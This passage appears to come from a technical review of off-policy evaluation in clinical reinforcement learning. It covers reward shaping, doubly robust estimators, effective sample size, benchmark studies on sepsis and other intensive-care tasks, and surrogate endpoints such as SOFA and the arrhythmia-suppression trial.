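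Shaping can favor the wrong final state if the potential isn't zero when an episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible final states. The first earns a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. With any discount factor above about 0.1, shaping makes the second state look better. Grześ shows that setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops prevents this, even if the same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that continue.

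Sepsis records often stop after 72 hours, while the patient is still in intensive care. The potential has to be zero at this cut-off too, or the estimate will include a bonus for good physiology at that point.

### From shaping to the doubly robust estimator

WIS applies a single weight to each patient's whole return, in which the intermediate potentials have already cancelled, so they cannot make its estimate more precise. PDIS weights each step separately, so the potentials cancel only on average, and what remains for individual patients can offset noise in the original rewards.

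For one patient, PDIS on the shaped reward, with the starting potential added back, is

Φ(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ wₜ (rₜ + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ))

Collecting the two terms that contain each potential gives

Σₜ γᵗ [wₜ rₜ − (wₜ − wₜ₋₁) Φ(sₜ)]

where the weight before the first decision is 1. The next action ratio averages 1 for patients with the same history, so wₜ − wₜ₋₁ averages zero and the potential does not bias the estimate. Statisticians call such a term a control variate: its average is known, and subtracting it reduces the variance if it moves with the noise.

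Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an estimator with almost the same formula:

DR = Σₜ γᵗ [wₜ rₜ − wₜ Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) + wₜ₋₁ V̂(sₜ)]

Here Q̂ is a learned estimate of the value of each treatment in each state, and V̂ is its average over the treatments that the target policy would choose. If Q̂ gives every treatment in a state the same value, Φ(s), then V̂(s) is also Φ(s), and the doubly robust (DR) estimate equals the PDIS estimate computed from the shaped reward, plus the potential of the starting state. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, DR reduces to ordinary PDIS.

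The doubly robust (DR) estimator starts from the predicted value of the patient's first state and corrects it with weighted prediction errors. When the predictions are good, the errors are small, so a large weight distorts the estimate less. The estimator is called doubly robust because, with enough data, its estimate is correct if either the weights or the value function is correct.

### The ten-step example with a potential

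In the ten-step example, every patient earns a reward of 1 at the end, and PDIS has a variance of 139.7 per patient. Suppose the potential is a constant c before the end and zero at the end. The first nine shaped rewards are then 0 and the last is 1 − c. If W is the patient's importance weight after ten steps, the estimate is c + (1 − c)W.

| Potential before the end | Estimate from one patient | Variance |
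|---|---|---|
| 0 | W | 139.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.2W | 5.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 − 0.5W | 34.9 |
| 3 | 3 − 2W | 559 |

With a potential of 0.8, a study would need about 560 patients for a standard error of 0.1, compared with 14,000 without shaping. An inaccurate potential can still help, but a value below 0 or above 2 makes the estimate noisier than it would be without shaping. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) derives the same threshold of twice the reward for the updates that an algorithm makes while learning a policy. It warns that the threshold is easy to cross when the potential describes an optimal policy and the current policy is poor.

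DR can be useful even when its predictions are crude. In a simulated task of driving an underpowered car out of a valley, Jiang and Li tested a version of DR whose predictions depended only on the number of steps left. It was usually more accurate than per-step importance sampling, whether weighted or unweighted.

Real outcomes are uncertain, which limits how much shaping can reduce the variance. Suppose 80% of patients survive regardless of treatment, and the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death. The variance of PDIS is then 112. The best potential is each patient's probability of survival given the current state, and how much it reduces the variance depends on how early the outcome can be predicted from the state.

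| When the state reveals who will survive | Variance with the best potential |
|---|---|
| At the end of step 10 | 22.5 |
| After step 5 | 1.9 |
| On arrival | 0.16 |

A good potential moves the reward to the step where the patient's prospects change, so PDIS multiplies it only by the ratios up to that step. If the outcome depends on chance at the last step, the unpredictable part is still multiplied by all ten ratios. Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased estimator can avoid this remaining noise when only the end of an episode is rewarded and nothing more is known about how patients' conditions evolve. In that setting, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than DR with the exact value function.

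Shaping can also help fitted Q-evaluation (FQE). In the earlier illustration, a reward of 100 at step 18 shrank to 84.3 at the first step because each fit lost 1%. With a potential of 80, only the remaining 20 points pass through the fits. Adding the potential back would give an estimate of 96.9 at the first step.

### Where the potential comes from

A model of mortality risk is a natural starting point for the potential. Any function of the state is valid, so the model that Frost and colleagues trained can be used even though it predicts outcomes under the doctors' treatment rather than the target policy's. If the weights are correct, the model's errors affect only the variance of the estimate.

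The exact value function is not always the best potential. Suppose there is a single decision, and everyone who receives the recommended treatment survives while everyone else dies. Doctors give the treatment 50% of the time and the target policy gives it 90% of the time, so the target policy's true value is 0.9. Using that value as the potential gives an estimate of 1.08 for patients who received the treatment and 0.72 for the others. A potential of 1.125 gives 0.9 for both groups, although 1.125 cannot be a probability of survival. DR with a separate value for each treatment would also give 0.9 for both groups, using values that are valid probabilities.

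In *Shaping Control Variates for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Parbhoo, Gottesman and Doshi-Velez (2020) fit the potential to minimize the variance of the estimate. Their method, SCOPE, learns one number per state, whereas the doubly robust (DR) estimator needs one for each treatment in each state, or 25 per state in the sepsis task. They argue that this makes SCOPE easier to fit when rewards are sparse and a learned value function is likely to be poor. However, some of the data must be set aside to fit the potential. Setting aside 30% worked best in a small grid task, and 35% worked best in simulators of HIV and cancer treatment.

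SCOPE's formula estimates the value of the shaped reward, so the starting potential must be added back to get the original value. *Reward-Shaping Control Variates for Off-Policy Evaluation Under Sparse Rewards* (Majumdar, Doshi-Velez and Parbhoo) instead subtracts the shaping term's average, so that the term has a mean of zero, and multiplies it by a coefficient chosen to minimize the estimate's variance. In the ten-step example, a coefficient of 1.25 would turn the potential of 0.8 into a perfect one, and 1/3 would do the same for the harmful potential of 3. The exact coefficient never increases the variance, but researchers have to estimate it from the same kind of noisy weights, so this guarantee is weaker for a small sample.

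### Do published clinical rewards have this form?

Most dense clinical rewards are not potential-based. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) checks two clinical reward formulations and finds that neither fits the potential-based form. A reward for the level of a score, such as the NEWS2 penalty, does not fit because it accumulates while the patient's condition stays the same. A quick test is whether the undiscounted rewards add up to zero over any series of changes that returns the patient to the starting state, as potential-based rewards must.

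The SOFA and lactate reward of Raghu and colleagues fails this test in two ways. A patient whose SOFA score stays at 8 loses 0.025 at every step. A patient whose lactate goes from 4 to 5 to 6 and back to 4 loses a total of 1.12, while one whose lactate goes from 4 to 6 to 5 and back to 4 gains 1.12. Since the reward is +15 for survival and −15 for death, either cycle changes the total reward by as much as a change of 3.7 percentage points in survival. Klassen describes a simpler case in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize riding away, and the program learned to ride in circles.

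The plain change in SOFA, which Zhang and colleagues use as a dense reward, comes much closer to leaving the estimated quantity unchanged. Without discounting, it has the right form except that the last score still counts. Its value is therefore the value of the survival reward minus 0.3 for each SOFA point at the last reading, plus a constant that depends only on the patients' starting scores. A four-point difference in the last score changes the value by 1.2, as much as a difference of 1.2 percentage points in survival does under their reward of ±50.

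Discounting introduces another small difference:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is proper shaping, and the rest is a reward term that depends on the level of the score. At γ = 0.99, a SOFA score of 10 lowers the reward by an extra 0.03 per step, or about 0.5 over 18 steps. This is small compared with the reward for survival, but at γ = 0.9 the reduction per step would be ten times as large.

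medR, the reward written by a language model, also keeps the potential-based form, but Xu and colleagues deliberately left survival out of it. They argue that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment, so they use mortality to check the reward instead. After the intermediate potentials cancel, medR's return consists of the discounted potential at the end, minus the starting potential and the dose penalties.

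If medR set the final potential to zero, every course of treatment would receive the same total reward apart from its dose penalties, and the best policy would be to give the lowest possible doses. All of medR's reward for better health therefore comes from the final term, which the theorem requires to be zero. Researchers could still use the same potential to evaluate survival if they restored the terminal reward, set the potential to zero at the end and removed the dose penalty. They would keep the penalty only if they wanted the value to include treatment burden.

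A dense reward that changes the estimated quantity can be the right choice if clinicians care about time in shock or a drug's side effects, but the resulting estimates do not measure survival, even if they are less noisy.

### Shaping from ventilation guidelines

Clinical guidelines are another possible source of a potential. *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care* (den Hengst, Otten et al., 2024) used a filter to block ventilator settings that guidelines prohibit, both during and after learning, and turned recommendations about the patient's condition into shaping rewards. The filtered policies chose safe settings more often than the unconstrained ones, with a limited loss of estimated return, but the shaping rewards had no positive effect.

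Suppose a guideline recommends keeping blood oxygen in a certain range. A bonus of 1 for every hour in range changes the objective, because a policy can collect it repeatedly. A potential of 1 for being in range adds 1 to the reward when the patient enters the range and subtracts 1 when the patient leaves or the episode ends. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the potential can only make learning faster or steadier. A null result from adding it would therefore be weak evidence about whether the guideline is good for patients.

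Shaping the training reward also does not improve the overlap between the learned policy and the doctors' choices. Den Hengst and colleagues report a low effective sample size for their learned policies, especially the deterministic ones.

### Wrong weights and hidden information

The potential leaves the average estimate unchanged only if the action ratios are correct. Suppose that in the ten-step example, where the true value is 1, an error in the estimated behaviour policy makes the ratios 10% too large on average at every step. The average weight after ten steps is then 2.59, and so is the average PDIS estimate without a potential. A potential of 0.8 lowers the average estimate to 1.32, a potential of 1 gives the true value, and a potential of 3 gives −2.19. The choice of potential can therefore reduce or increase both bias and variance.

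This protection is weakest against unmeasured confounding, which can distort both the weights and the learned values. If doctors gave more vasopressor to patients who looked worse in ways nobody recorded, the estimated ratios would be wrong, and a value function fitted to the same records would wrongly attribute some of the deaths to the drug.

Hidden information is less serious if it did not influence the doctors' treatment choices. Potentials that depend only on the recorded history still cancel on average, so the estimate remains unbiased if the importance ratios are correct. But these potentials are the same for patients with identical records, so differences in those patients' outcomes remain as noise.

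Large importance weights can also make a DR estimate inaccurate even when its value function is reasonable. Gottesman and colleagues included DR and a weighted version of it in their sepsis experiments, where the unweighted estimates fell far outside the possible range. Raghu and colleagues used Jiang and Li's method to evaluate their sepsis policy and cautioned that the results might be unreliable. Majumdar and colleagues found that their learned potentials reduced variance mainly near the terminal reward and did little to shape earlier steps.

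## What experiments show about reward density and evaluation

If the mechanisms described so far are right, per-step weighting should benefit from rewards that arrive early, and FQE should lose less of a reward that passes through fewer fits. Changing the reward should not fix an estimate that depends on two or three patients. Testing these predictions directly requires a simulator, where researchers can run the target policy and observe its true value. With patient records, they can check whether an estimate is plausible, but not how far it is from the true value.

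### A general benchmark

Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, none of them medical. For each condition they ran the target policy 10,000 times to find its true value, and they repeated every estimate with ten random seeds. Their conditions included both sparse and dense rewards, but in seven of the eight environments the density is fixed, and it varies between environments along with other features. The versions of Mountain Car, the underpowered-car task that Jiang and Li also used, give rewards only at the end and run for 250 steps, while the gridworlds give rewards at many steps and run for 25. If an estimator does better in a gridworld, the difference may therefore be unrelated to reward density.

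Only the Graph environment, a small network of positions with episodes of 4 or 16 steps, lets researchers switch between dense and sparse rewards while keeping everything else the same. Per-step weighting changes nothing when the only reward is terminal and all episodes have the same length, so any advantage it has in Graph must come from the dense settings. Voloshin and colleagues recommend weighted PDIS, the best of the four importance sampling methods, when episodes are short and the policies are similar, and they give Graph as the typical case. This recommendation fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because weighted PDIS was seldom close to the best of all 33 methods.

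Voloshin and colleagues name the main drivers of accuracy as the fit of the value model, the length of the episode, the distance between the two policies, the quality of the estimated behaviour policy, and randomness in the environment. Reward density is not on the list, but this is not evidence that it is unimportant, because only one environment could isolate its effect. The benchmark is evidence against the idea that a terminal reward alone makes FQE fail, since Mountain Car is one of the typical cases for which they recommend FQE. But Mountain Car is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is not true of patients.

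### A simulated clinic with a mixed reward

EpiCare, a simulator by Hargrave and colleagues, is closer to medicine. A patient has one of 16 hidden disease states, and the policy chooses among 16 treatments for up to eight visits. The episode ends early with remission (+64) or an adverse event (−64). On each visit that doesn't end the episode, the policy loses up to 4 points for symptoms, plus the cost of treatment. Hargrave and colleagues rescale the results so that the best possible return is 100.

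They trained seven kinds of policy in eight versions of the environment, four times each. They then estimated each policy's value from 131,072 test episodes of a simulated randomised trial, and compared the estimate with the policy's average return over 1,000 new episodes. The table gives the root-mean-square error, with one row for each learning algorithm. BC (behavioural cloning) imitates the recorded treatment. The direct method is a regression model of returns, simpler than FQE.

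| Policy | IS | PDIS | WIS | Weighted PDIS | Direct method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 12.3 |
| AWAC | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 8.4 | 11.8 |
| EDAC | 32.7 | 35.6 | 61.4 | 36.7 | 23.0 |
| TD3+BC | 81.0 | 112.8 | 36.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| IQL | 37.1 | 38.3 | 35.0 | 30.7 | 46.9 |
| DQN | 35.4 | 57.9 | 10.9 | 44.4 | 93.5 |
| CQL | 37.7 | 56.0 | 10.7 | 46.9 | 106.4 |

Per-step weighting generally did not help. PDIS was never more accurate than ordinary importance sampling, and weighted PDIS beat WIS for only two of the seven policies. For CQL, the best policy, weighted PDIS had more than four times the error of WIS.

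The signs of the rewards partly explain this. Suppose a patient loses 6 points at each of the first two visits and reaches remission at the third, and the action ratio is 3 at every visit. Ordinary importance sampling multiplies the return of 52 by 27, which gives 1,404. PDIS multiplies the remission bonus by 27 but the penalties only by 3 and 9, which gives 1,656. The heavily weighted patients already cause most of the variance, and PDIS makes their contributions larger because it subtracts less for the penalties. But an 18% increase is too small to explain the whole rise from 37.7 to 56.0 for CQL.

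Weighted PDIS has a further problem when episodes differ in length. Suppose remission earns a reward of 64, there are no costs, and all patients have equal weights. If half of the patients reach remission at the first visit and the rest at the second, the true value is 64. But if the estimator divides the second visit's rewards by the weights of only those patients still in treatment, it adds 32 for the first visit and 64 for the second, for a total of 96. To prevent this, the denominator must still include patients who have finished treatment. Studies that report weighted PDIS may therefore use estimators that behave quite differently.

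The distance between the policies mattered far more than the choice of weights. All four importance sampling methods had single-digit errors for BC and AWAC, the two policies most likely to choose the recorded treatment. If a trial picks uniformly among 16 treatments at each visit, a deterministic policy would match on average only one patient in 65,536 over four visits, or two in the whole test set. The test set is about 45 times the size of the largest real trial of this type, which had 2,876 patients.

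Even the error of 10.7 for CQL is large compared with the differences between good policies. In the first of the eight environments, the true returns of CQL, DQN and IQL were 79.4, 77.0 and 76.5. WIS could rank these three reliably only if it overestimated or underestimated them all by similar amounts.

Hargrave and colleagues did not vary the reward, so their experiment does not show whether a sparse version would have been easier or harder to evaluate. It does show that a per-step estimator can fail to beat WIS even with intermediate rewards, known randomisation and far more data than a hospital has.

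### Three rewards on the same sepsis records

Luo and colleagues varied the reward, but they used real records, for which the policies' true values are unknown. Their 17,550 evaluations combine ten policies, nine measures, 13 patient groups, three rewards and five random seeds. All of these evaluations use the same test patients, so they are not independent.

Five of the ten policies are deliberately naive. The table compares their WIS estimates on the whole test set with the doctors' average return.

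| Policy | Terminal reward (±100) | SOFA and lactate (±15) | NEWS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 61.54 | 9.47 | −4.39 |
| Never treat | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |
| Always give the maximum | −89.05 | −12.25 | −4.62 |
| Alternate at random between the two | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |
| Choose uniformly at random | 86.80 | 16.26 | −3.84 |
| Choose at the doctors' overall frequencies | 86.87 | 16.43 | −3.78 |

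Four of the five naive policies beat the doctors under the first two rewards, and two do so under NEWS2. Despite this drop, the dense NEWS2 reward does not seem to make evaluation more trustworthy, given the repeated numbers.

The estimate for two of the naive policies is 84.29, exactly the discounted return of a survivor with an 18-step record. Nearly all the weight must therefore be on one such patient, or on several with the same return. The two policies also agree to two decimal places under the other rewards, which suggests that it is a single patient who received neither drug. Likewise, the estimate of 86.87 is the return of a survivor with a 15-step record. The evaluation is therefore comparing one patient's return with the doctors' average.

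This explains why fewer naive policies appear to outperform the doctors under NEWS2. Most patients survived, so the patient who dominates the estimate is probably a survivor. Under the terminal reward, any survivor's return is at least 84.29, well above the doctors' average of 61.54. Under NEWS2, a survivor's return can be above or below the doctors' average, depending on how ill the patient was and for how long. The untreated patient scored −4.58, slightly worse than the doctors' average of −4.39, so the naive policies appear worse than the doctors, but the estimate is no more reliable than it was under the terminal reward.

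The same pattern is clearer in the subgroup of patients whose NEWS2 score fell quickly but with large fluctuations. For the policy that follows the doctors' overall frequencies, the terminal reward gives an estimate of −94.02, which implies that almost all patients would die. The NEWS2 reward gives −3.38, marginally better than the doctors' −3.41. WIS weights do not depend on the reward, so both estimates for this policy use the same patients and the same weights. Across the five naive policies in this subgroup, the terminal estimates range from −94 to +89, and the NEWS2 estimates only from −3.51 to −3.14. The NEWS2 range is narrow partly because a death subtracts only one point, so it is less reassuring than it looks.

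Under the terminal and SOFA rewards, the value model's errors cluster at high estimates and peak near 100 and 15, the sizes of the two terminal rewards. A model that predicts about 0 just before the end would make errors of this size whether the patient lived or died. Under NEWS2, the same failure could produce an error of at most 2, because the last step can subtract at most one point for the score and one for death. The largest tenth of the NEWS2 errors on the test set range from about 0.6 to 1.8, so the model may be missing the final step there too, and the small reward scale would make the problem harder to see.

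The doubly robust estimates support this suspicion. Under the terminal reward, the estimates for all ten policies lie between −0.95 and −0.35, while the doctors' average return was 61.54. Under NEWS2, they lie between −1.55 and −0.14, while the doctors' average was −4.39. One of the ten policies is a neural network trained to imitate the doctors, so its estimates should be close to the doctors' averages, but they are −0.54 and −0.36. Either the estimates are on a different scale from the doctors' returns, or they are badly wrong under both the sparse and the dense reward.

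Luo and colleagues attribute the better error pattern under NEWS2 to a smoother reward. They may be right, but the rewards they compared also differ in density and scale. The terminal reward is sparse and large, NEWS2 is dense and small, and the SOFA reward is dense with a large final reward. The SOFA reward shows the same error pattern as the terminal one, so a reward at every step is evidently not enough to improve the pattern. The size of the final reward relative to the earlier ones fits the results better. The value model was also just a single linear layer that used the last 12 hours of data, and a more flexible model might have predicted survival better.

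### How many patients carry the estimate

Few of these problems would be visible without the effective sample size (ESS). *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee, 2026) reports the ESS for five policies on 500 held-out patients. The main policy, which builds on a language model, has an ESS of 1.9, with one patient carrying two-thirds of the total weight. The ESS is 1.0 for both a policy learned with a conventional value network and a random policy.

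Lee calculated these figures after capping the action ratio at each step, which changed 47% of the main policy's ratios. Capping reduces variance but biases the estimate, and the ESS was still below two patients. Changing the reward could not change this ESS, because it depends only on the weights. In Rhee's much larger stroke registry, the ESS was 93.6 out of 44,894. Lee points out that the ESS of the weights is not the sample size available to FQE, although poor overlap is a problem for FQE too.

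The choice of model for the doctors' behaviour can change the ESS considerably. Sun and Tang tried a neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier, but they present evaluations only with the classifier because the network gave a low ESS. They fitted the classifier separately on each part of the data, including the test set, which gives it an advantage. If a patient's own record counts among the k nearest neighbours, the estimated probability of the recorded dose cannot fall below 1/k, which limits every ratio to about k. This raises the ESS by making the weights steadier, but the estimated probabilities may be less accurate. Researchers would need to check that the behaviour model is well calibrated on new patients before treating the higher ESS as an improvement.

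### Policies trained on sparse, dense and mixed rewards

Other experiments vary the training reward and compare the resulting policies. In the medR experiments, Xu and colleagues trained policies on a terminal reward of ±100, on a dense physiological reward, on a mixture of the two, and on their own reward. They scored all the policies by WIS under a separate reward, generated by a language model that was not used in training. The brackets contain 95% bootstrap intervals.

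| Training reward | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (doctors) | −54.5 (−55.5 to −53.5) | −56.9 (−57.3 to −56.6) | −87.6 (−92.5 to −82.8) |
| Sparse | −45.3 (−46.5 to −44.0) | −31.1 (−32.9 to −29.2) | −35.0 (−51.3 to −17.4) |
| Dense | −13.1 (−14.0 to −12.2) | −25.0 (−26.5 to −23.6) | −39.0 (−51.8 to −26.1) |
| Mixed | −17.7 (−18.9 to −16.6) | −24.3 (−25.6 to −23.2) | −35.6 (−51.8 to −19.9) |
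| medR (with GPT-4) | −12.4 (−13.1 to −11.6) | −19.0 (−20.8 to −17.1) | −34.7 (−52.7 to −16.5) |

Scoring all policies with the same reward is good practice because it gives all the numbers in a column the same unit. The experiment provides some evidence about how rewards affect learning. In sepsis and ventilation, policies trained on dense or mixed rewards score higher than those trained on survival alone. In dialysis, with 857 patients, the intervals overlap almost completely.

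The comparison shows little about evaluation because every row of the table uses the same estimator and scoring reward. A higher score also does not necessarily mean a better policy. A policy trained to keep patients alive may score lower on a language model's reward because it was optimized for a different goal. The scores would show which policy is better only if the scoring reward were a good measure of patients' health.

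There are also reasons to doubt the estimates. Among sepsis patients who survived, the learned policies chose the same combined dose as the doctors at 25% to 28% of the hourly steps. If agreement at each step were independent, a rate of 27.5% would produce ten matches in a row in about one in 400,000 patients, and the study has 7,501. Agreement probably clusters within patients, so such runs should be more common than that, but the ESS is still likely to be very low over records of up to 72 steps. The main results do not include the ESS. The interval for the policy trained on the dense reward is also slightly narrower than the doctors' own (1.8 against 2.0 points), even though the doctors' figure weights every patient equally. A weighted estimate can have an interval this narrow if the patients with large weights happen to have similar returns, or if patients who should have the largest weights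 are missing from the sample.

Xu and colleagues summarize the sepsis result as a WIS score 77.3% higher than the doctors'. That percentage depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If the reward used for scoring gave every patient 60 extra points, the doctors' score would rise from −54.5 to 5.5 and the policy's from −12.4 to 47.6, so the same policy would score 766% higher than the doctors.

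*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, a study in *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*, compares seven training rewards made from three components, used alone and in every combination. The policy with the highest doubly robust estimate, 0.231, was trained on two components that gave −0.180 and −0.025 on their own. Adding the third component lowered the estimate to 0.155. The doctors' value was −0.029.

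The study also gives a mortality rate for each policy, from 11.3% for the best to 17.2% for the worst, with 14.5% for the doctors. No patient received these policies, so the mortality rates are estimates too. Mortality falls almost in a straight line as the value rises, which suggests that the study derived the rates from the values. If so, they restate the result in clinical terms and are not separate evidence for it.

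Tan and colleagues judge policies on clinical outcomes, so they do not need a reward to score them. Their cohort has 25,370 intensive care stays, and the comparison includes policies trained on conventional outcome-based rewards. Policies trained on the dense reward from discharge summaries were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, while mortality was about the same. The pattern also held in external data. A dense reward should produce this result if it captures recovery as well as survival. But the result comes from regressions on past records, so severity of illness may confound it, and the study does not test whether a dense reward makes OPE more accurate.

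### Time steps and resampling

Sun and Tang keep their sparse survival reward fixed and vary the number of steps. In their 80-hour records, the final reward is weighted by a product of up to 10 ratios with 8-hour steps and up to 80 ratios with 1-hour steps. They warn that the longer product directly increases the variance.

To keep the weights usable, they softened each policy and capped the weights. A softened policy follows its own recommendation 90% of the time and the doctors' estimated habits otherwise, so no weight is zero, but each disagreement with the doctor still multiplies the weight by exactly 0.1. The cap is 1.438ᴴ, where H is the number of steps. For an 80-hour record, the cap is 38 with 8-hour steps, about 1,430 with 4-hour steps and about 4 trillion with 1-hour steps. It is strict for long steps and hardly restrictive for short ones, so the estimates for different step sizes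 balance bias and variance differently.

They address this by testing policies on each other's data. To evaluate a 4-hour policy on hourly records, they repeat its action four times. To evaluate an hourly policy on 4-hour records, they repeat its first action and add up the doses. They can then compare policies learned with different step sizes on the same patients, over the same number of steps. Research on reward density has no equally careful comparison.

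Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, used a simulator of type 1 diabetes, so they could compare their estimates of each policy's return with its true return. The reward was dense, positive while blood glucose was in the target range and negative when it was too high or too low. A simulated expert adjusted the insulin at irregular intervals. They trained policies on the original records, on records interpolated to every 10-minute step, and on records averaged into 2-hour or 4-hour bins. They then used FQE to estimate each policy's return from the version of the data it was trained on.

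FQE was reasonably accurate on the original and interpolated records. On the binned records, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the expert's for policies that actually matched the expert or did worse. The reward was dense in every case, so dense rewards did not prevent this overestimation.

Averaging the data within time bins changed the apparent order of events. In one example, a patient ate and then received a sharp increase in insulin, but in the binned record the increase appears to come first. A policy that learns from such data can choose doses that look excellent but do not work, and FQE repeats the mistake because it uses the same data. Most sepsis studies bin their records in the same way, so rewards based on SOFA or lactate are calculated from the binned values. Frost and colleagues tested FQE only in the diabetes task, with continuous doses, and did not test it with a sparse reward,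 so the size of the error in either sepsis or sparse-reward tasks is unknown.

### Why values under different rewards cannot be compared

The value of random dosing under the terminal reward can't be compared with its value under the NEWS2 reward, because the two are in different units. Less obvious comparisons between rewards fail for the same reason.

Dividing the error by the true value, as Voloshin and colleagues do, works well for comparing estimators under one reward but can mislead when comparing results across rewards. Suppose the true value is 0.5 and the typical error is 0.1, so the relative squared error is 0.1² / 0.5², or 0.04. If every patient receives one extra point regardless of treatment, the true value becomes 1.5, and an estimator that adds the point still has an error of 0.1. The relative squared error falls to 0.0044, although the estimate is no more useful for choosing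 a treatment.

A narrower interval can also be misleading. Suppose two policies differ in mortality by 5 percentage points, in a population where 20% of patients die. Under an undiscounted terminal reward of ±100, their values differ by 10 points and individual returns have a standard deviation of 80, a ratio of 0.125. Under the NEWS2 reward, the same difference in mortality changes the value by 0.05 points. If individual returns have a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 0.025. The NEWS2 estimate has a much smaller standard error, but detecting the difference in mortality would take 25 times as many patients. If the better policy also lowers the NEWS2 score during the stay, the gap between the two rewards is smaller, and the dense reward might even need fewer patients to distinguish the policies.

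A fairer measure is the error in the estimated difference between two policies, divided by the true difference. It stays the same if researchers multiply the reward by a constant or add the same amount to every return. Another fairer measure is how often the estimator ranks two policies correctly. Both still depend on the goal, because the policy that scores higher on a dense reward based on physiology may have lower survival.

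### The experiment that is still missing

None of the clinical studies changes only the density of the reward and then compares the estimates with true values.

| Study | What changed | Rewards used for evaluation | True value known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hargrave and colleagues | Estimator and policy | One mixed reward | Yes |
| Luo and colleagues | Reward, estimator and policy | Three, on different scales | No |
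| Xu and colleagues | Training reward | One generated reward | No |
| Sun and Tang | Time step | One sparse reward | No |
| Frost and colleagues | Resampling | One dense reward | Yes |

Researchers could run a better test with existing simulators. EpiCare lets them change the reward's bonus, its penalties and the amounts subtracted for treatment and symptoms. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) uses ICU-Sepsis, a simulated decision process built from the same intensive care records as many sepsis studies. Researchers can calculate a policy's exact value in ICU-Sepsis under any reward they choose.

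The experiment would use one simulated set of patients, one behaviour policy and a fixed list of target policies, some close to current practice and some far from it. It would apply every estimator to the same episodes under several reward functions. One would reward only survival, and the others would add potential-based shaping of varying quality. Because this shaping does not change the quantity being estimated, the errors under different reward functions would be in the same unit, and any difference between them would come from the timing of the reward.

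A second set of rewards would separate the factors that Luo and colleagues had to vary together. It could include terminal rewards of ±1 and ±100, and NEWS2 rewards with death penalties of 1 and 100. If FQE fails mainly because the final reward is large, its errors should be worst when that reward is much larger than the others, whether or not the earlier steps carry rewards. If reward scale alone causes problems for the neural network, ±1 and ±100 should give different relative errors. Because the two NEWS2 rewards define different values, researchers would have to compare them by how well they rank the policies, both by the reward itself and by survival.

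Repeating the experiment a few hundred times with 500, 5,000 and 50,000 patients would show whether dense rewards help at the size of a real hospital database or only with far more data. Each run should report bias, variance and the ESS at every step, since an average error can hide a few disastrous estimates. Because a benefit that appears only when the behaviour policy is known exactly would be of little use in a hospital, researchers could then repeat the experiment with binned records, an estimated behaviour policy and a hidden measure of severity that influences the doctors' choices.

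## When a dense reward measures the wrong thing

Even a perfect experiment on reward density would test only whether an estimate is close to the policy's value under the chosen reward, not whether that reward is a good one.

### Surrogates that improve while patients do worse

Most dense clinical rewards are based on a *surrogate*, a measurement that stands in for an outcome that matters to patients. Cardiology has a well-known example of how this can fail. After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Doctors hoped that suppressing these beats would prevent sudden death. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) compared two suppressing drugs, encainide and flecainide, with placebo in 1,498 patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%),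 compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, the cause of death doctors had hoped to prevent, killed 43 patients on a drug and 16 on placebo.

The drugs could easily have scored higher than placebo under a dense reward. For example, suppose the reward is 1 point for each day without frequent extra beats, over 300 days, and patients have such days 80% of the time on a drug and 20% of the time on placebo. If deaths occur halfway through on average, the drug has a value of about 230 and the placebo about 59. With hundreds of patients and 300 readings each, the estimate would be very precise. To reverse the ranking, the designer would need a penalty of more than 3,500 points per death, nearly twelve times the maximum total reward of 300. Penalties for non-fatal events would not have revealed the harm, because fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were equally common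 in both groups.

Something similar happened in septic shock with 546C88, a drug that raises blood pressure by blocking production of nitric oxide, which widens blood vessels. A 2004 trial in *Critical Care Medicine* tested it in 797 patients. Doctors adjusted the dose to keep mean arterial pressure between 70 and 90 mmHg while trying to withdraw other vasopressors. After 28 days, 59% of the patients on the drug had died, compared with 49% on placebo, and the trial was stopped early. An hourly reward for adequate blood pressure, like the one Futoma and colleagues used, stays at its maximum as long as the pressure stays up, regardless of the drug's effect on the heart.

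SOFA covers six organ systems, and there is better evidence on how well it stands in for mortality. *SOFA and mortality endpoints in randomized controlled trials* (De Grooth, Geenen and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 87 intensive care trials that reported both. For each trial, it compared the treatment's effect on SOFA with its effect on mortality. The slope in the table is the difference in the log odds of death associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in SOFA.

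| SOFA measure | Trials | Slope (95% interval) | Share of mortality effect explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed day | 58 | 0.35 (−0.04 to 0.75) | 3% |
| Change from baseline | 25 | 0.70 (0.26 to 1.14) | 32% |

These results favour rewarding changes in SOFA over rewarding its level. Without discounting, Zhang and colleagues' formula adds up to −0.3 times the change in SOFA between the first and last readings, which is close to the measure that did better in the trials. But that measure still left about two-thirds of the mortality effect unexplained, and some treatments moved SOFA and mortality in opposite directions. Most of the trials were also small, with a median of 64 patients.

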